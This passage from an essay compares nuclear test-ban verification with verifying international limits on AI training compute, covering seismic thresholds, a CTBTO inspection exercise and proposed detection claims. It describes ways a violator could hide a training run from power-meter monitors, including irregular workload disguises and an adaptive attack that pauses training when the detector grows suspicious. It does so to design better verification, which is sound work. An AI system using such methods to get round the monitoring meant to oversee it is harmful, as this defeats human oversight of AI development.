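The same companies could supply training runs of known size, the equivalent of explosions with known yields. A developer can count the operations in its own training run far more precisely than anyone can measure a bomb's yield. But the published experiments so far have used between one and eight chips, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Going from eight chips to 80,000 is a much larger extrapolation than the one the Geneva experts made in 1958 from the single Rainier shot. One guess is that the error would be in the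 verifier's favour, since thousands of chips working in step should be easier to detect than eight.

Seismologists also agreed on a standard form for their claims, the detection threshold, which anyone could check against later results. AI researchers report accuracy, detection per five-minute recording, detection per hidden episode, or the share of a machine's capacity that a violator could hide. None of these is expressed as a size of training run, the quantity a treaty would limit.

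Independent checks are harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear tests. Stations outside the treaty's network helped to identify North Korea's first test, and open data revealed the American mistake over the Kara Sea earthquake. Every state that has signed the test ban treaty can receive the full data stream from Vienna, and researchers can argue over the same seismograms for years, as they have over the event of May 2010. Outsiders can examine satellite images of data centres in the same way, but they could not examine power or network readings from inside one, because the operator would regard those as trade or state secrets.

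Console describes how seismologists from rival countries worked together from 1976, two decades before the treaty opened for signature. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as evidence that rivals can develop verification together while they compete. By contrast, the published AI experiments each come from a single research team. Daley thinks an AI counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts would have to work in short cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, because AI is developing too fast for a twenty-year process.

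### A rehearsal in Namibia

No state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so the CTBTO rehearses inspections in field exercises. It held its third large exercise in Namibia's Erongo Region from 10 October to 20 November 2026, after earlier ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The organization brought in about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the inspection teams had to search about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's limit of 1,000.

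A task force of outside experts wrote the scenario, and the organizers placed physical evidence in the desert for the inspectors to find. Some participants played the inspected state and others played the countries that had requested the inspection. The exercise used no nuclear material, Floyd said in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview published during the exercise. He added that nobody can foresee everything when planning only on paper.

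The exercise can show how long a team takes to set up a base, how much ground it covers in a day, whether the equipment works together and whether the samples stay secure. A review of the 2008 and 2014 exercises, described in Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*, recommended better logistics and better ways of combining data. External evaluators took part in Namibia, so the CTBTO was not the only judge of its own performance.

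A rehearsal also shows which tools are not ready. Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, list what the CTBTO expected to have available. Most of the treaty's techniques were ready, including gravity mapping and measurements of radioactive xenon, neither of which inspectors had practised in 2008. Two important ones were not:

- **Argon-37.** This radioactive gas forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock. Laboratories elsewhere could analyse samples for it, but the equipment for measuring it in the field was still in development.
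- **Drilling.** Inspectors may have to drill to recover debris from an old explosion, and this existed only as a concept. The CTBTO had not practised it in 2008 or 2014 either.

The exercise cannot show how likely inspectors would be to find a real test. Three exercises in 18 years are too few, and the participants know that the organizers have hidden something for them. The organizers also planned interventions to speed up, disrupt or steer the team so that it would practise everything on the list. The ground contained no radioactive material, so the team relied on prepared data for some readings. Actors could not reproduce a government with something to hide, or the vote before a real inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve.

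Parties to an AI agreement could run a similar exercise at declared data centres to find out how long inspectors take to count 100,000 chips or whether tamper seals survive routine maintenance. It would provide little evidence about whether inspectors could find an undeclared data centre.

### Efficiency gains and falling thresholds

The limits on hiding an explosion in a cavity have not changed since the 1960s. The highest decoupling factor measured in a nuclear test is still 72, recorded in 1966, and the size of explosion useful to a weapons designer has not shrunk much. Meanwhile the seismic network has grown, so the monitors' position has generally improved.

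Limits on AI training become easier to evade over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. If they reduce it threefold a year, a run 81 times smaller would do the same job after four years. That is a larger reduction than the best cavity ever tested achieved in the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion. To give the same protection, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would then have to fall to about 10²⁴, which is too low for satellites to help enforce.

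Koopmanschap and Barten find that falling limits affect some parts of verification more than others. They divide the task into keeping known chips under control, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the limit falls, control and tracking cost more but do not become much harder, because they work chip by chip. Finding hidden chips does become harder, but if inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement starts. A determined search at the outset would then be worth far more than the same search five years later.

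More chips can also weaken an agreement whose rules stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their data centres keep growing. If one secretly resumes, it has more computing power than when the pause began, so it advances faster and the other has less time to respond. In one example, the country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later. Cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

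Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions such as computing power doubling every six months. The trend depends less on those assumptions than the dates do. A detection method that is fast enough in the first year of a pause may be too slow in the third, even if it still works as designed.

### A blast and a training run

A seismic network has only one chance to record an explosion. If a station is down or an earthquake is shaking the ground at that moment, the signal is lost. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so a verifier can watch continuously, check again and send inspectors while it is still under way.

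Repeated recordings improve detection less than they would if misses were independent, because the same disguise can hide a run each time. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. If each recording were an independent chance of detection, a run would have only about a 2% chance of going unnoticed for an hour. Yet about 13% of these runs went unnoticed for a whole day.

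The operator can also adapt during the run. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's attacks, the violator runs its own copy of the verifier's software, trains while the software's estimated probability of training is below 30%, and switches to other work when the estimate rises. The closest equivalent in nuclear testing is to wait for a large earthquake to hide the explosion, but a tester cannot pause an explosion halfway through. Training the software on this attack made the attack fail, which is an argument for changing detection software often and keeping the current version secret.

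Late detection is also a bigger problem in AI. If the network detects a nuclear test two days afterwards, the tester has gained data but still has to turn it into weapons, usually with more tests. If a verifier detects a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the verifier has, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning".

### Does the comparison flatter AI verification?

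*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which looks for precedents for governing solar geoengineering, stresses that the seismic network measures the forbidden act itself and does not depend on what states declare. For AI, a power meter can at best show that training took place, but governments worry about what the resulting model can do.

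Smaller projects may go undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges AI research harder to detect than the activities that past treaties restricted, because only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that detectors can find nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, while chips emit no such radiation.

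A test ban also relies on a proxy, since seismologists do not measure how dangerous a country's warheads are. Negotiators chose to ban tests because advanced weapons need them and because tests are detectable. Large training runs are a reasonable target for an AI agreement for the same reasons. Baker points out that AI verifiers also have a clear advantage, because far fewer companies make advanced chips than mine or process uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for ideal technical methods that do not exist yet.

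On-site inspection can verify large training runs at declared sites, where inspectors can monitor the chips, but it can't cover sites they haven't found. It also requires the inspected party's consent, and the test ban treaty's on-site inspections are still unavailable after thirty years. For undeclared sites, the IAEA before the 1990s is a better comparison than the seismic network. It checked declared facilities carefully while Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons nearby.

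Training compute is also a less stable proxy than explosive yield. A 10 kt explosion has roughly the same significance as it did in 1966, while a 10²⁵ FLOP training run produces a more capable model each year. Daley adds that developers can now gain capabilities without another training run by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem.

### A detection claim in seismic form

The treaty's critics and supporters have argued for decades about what a seismic threshold means, but at least they had one to argue about. An AI claim in the same form might read as follows:

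*If the operator of a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s secretly trains a model on it, an alarm will go off, with 90% probability, before the run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. One power meter takes two readings a second, and the operator cannot tamper with it. The operator disguises the training by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The meter raises no more than one false alarm a year.*

To turn the time until an alarm into a size of run, multiply it by the speed of the cluster:

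run size = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds until the alarm

Running at their peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 H100s perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so they need almost six days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Real training runs are slower, which gives the verifier more time. The table compares the claim with the National Research Council's estimate for the seismic network in 2007.

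| Entry | Seismic claim for Asia, late 2007 | AI claim | Best evidence for the AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | mb 3.4, about 90 tons in hard rock | 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 5.8 days of work | Calculated from peak speed |
| Probability | 90% | 90% | 87% within a day, in simulation |
| Instruments | At least three of 38 primary stations | One tamper-proof power meter | Nobody has shown that the meter would be tamper-proof |
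| Background | Noise measured at each station | Permitted work in the same building | Simulated, with no recordings from a real data centre |
| Assumed evasion | None | Irregular training cycle | Simulated, and unknown for disguises nobody has thought of |
| False alarms | No rate in the claim; analysts review each event | One a year | About one every three years, in simulation |

The detection probability falls slightly short of the claim, which should be lowered to 87%. Waiting the full six days would not help much, because in most of the missed runs the evidence did not build up over time. The false-alarm rate, 0.1% a day, is lower than it needs to be. Even if inspectors metered all of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, they would have between one false alarm every three days and slightly more than one a day. By comparison, on the day of North Korea's first nuclear test,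 the seismic network's software could not class ten events worldwide as harmless.

Every number in the last column comes from a calculation or a simulation. The seismic claim rests on years of recordings from working stations.

A claim about hidden sites would have more unknown values. An example might be that analysts will find any undeclared site of 10,000 H100s in a given country within six months, with 90% probability, even if the owner is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the only evidence on size is a single analysis of sites that nobody had tried to conceal. The probability under concealment, the time needed and the number of false alarms are all unknown.

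Neither claim covers a run spread over several sites, each too small to raise suspicion. To cover such a run, a claim would have to include the verifier's method for adding the sites together.

The IAEA offers another model for the wording. It defines how much material matters (8 kg of plutonium, for example) and aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites. It sets inspections one, three or twelve months apart, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Seismic thresholds do not include a deadline because a test is over in an instant. An AI agreement needs a deadline, and Gan's model suggests shortening it over time.

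### What AI verifiers could do now

AI verifiers can stage the violation they want to detect. Nuclear monitors have to use chemical explosions instead, as in Nevada in September 2026, and then argue about how the results apply to nuclear tests. A training run that a treaty might forbid is just computing, and no treaty forbids it yet. One team could secretly train models on a working cluster while another tries to detect the training without knowing when or whether it will happen.

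As with nuclear tests, 29 detections in 29 runs would show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If verifiers missed one run, they would need 46 runs in total to show the same. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 29 one-day runs on 1,000 chips would cost about $1.4 million, a fraction of what the Namibia exercise cost.

The main weakness of the existing experiments is their test conditions, rather than the number of trials. Kimpson detected all 188 hidden episodes, which supports a detection rate above 98% and is far stronger statistical evidence than six nuclear tests. But the result applies to one chip and one small model, and the researcher knew what was hidden. In the staged runs, a separate team should therefore design the disguises, and the verifiers should write down the detection rate they expect before they start. They should report results for new disguises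 separately, because Rahman and Tajdari's software did much worse on those.

The same approach would help find hidden sites. A government could ask a company to install 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building somewhere in a large region, then have analysts try to find it. Failed searches would be as informative as successful ones, and the false alarms would show how many hospitals and factories the analysts would have wanted to inspect.

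Once a system is running, its operators should publish the detection threshold it achieved each day. The seismic data centre already maps its threshold every hour, so NORSAR's analysts could compare the map for North Korea's first test with their own calculation. For AI, the daily figure would be the largest training run that could have gone undetected with the instruments working that day.

Such a figure would make equipment failures hard to ignore. Outages were common in the seismic trials of the 1990s, and even a meter that works 99% of the time is off for more than three and a half days a year. If those days were consecutive, the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s could perform up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unseen, more than half of a 10²⁶ limit. The rules should therefore treat a long outage as a reason to inspect.

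The published figure should also cover the whole process, from sensor to official alarm. Near Lop Nor, the data centre's event list falls well short of what its stations should record. The AI experiments have measured sensors and software, but not the analysts who would decide which alarms to pursue.

Treaties can prohibit some methods of evasion. Since SALT I in 1972, Soviet and American treaties have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's monitoring, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes. An AI agreement could similarly forbid operators to disguise the power rhythm of their chips. Honest operators would have little reason to use the best known disguise, since it nearly doubles the computing needed. They may have good reasons to smooth their power draw, such as protecting the electricity grid, so the rule would need to include an approved way to do that.

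Governments would also have to agree beforehand on what to do when the evidence is unclear. Daley recommends tests with agreed assumptions about the evader, independent replication and published error ranges, so that opponents cannot present every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Critics of the test ban made that argument about decoupling for decades, and no one had enough measurements to answer them. The two governments handled uncertainty better in the 1974 threshold treaty by agreeing in advance to tolerate an occasional slight breach.
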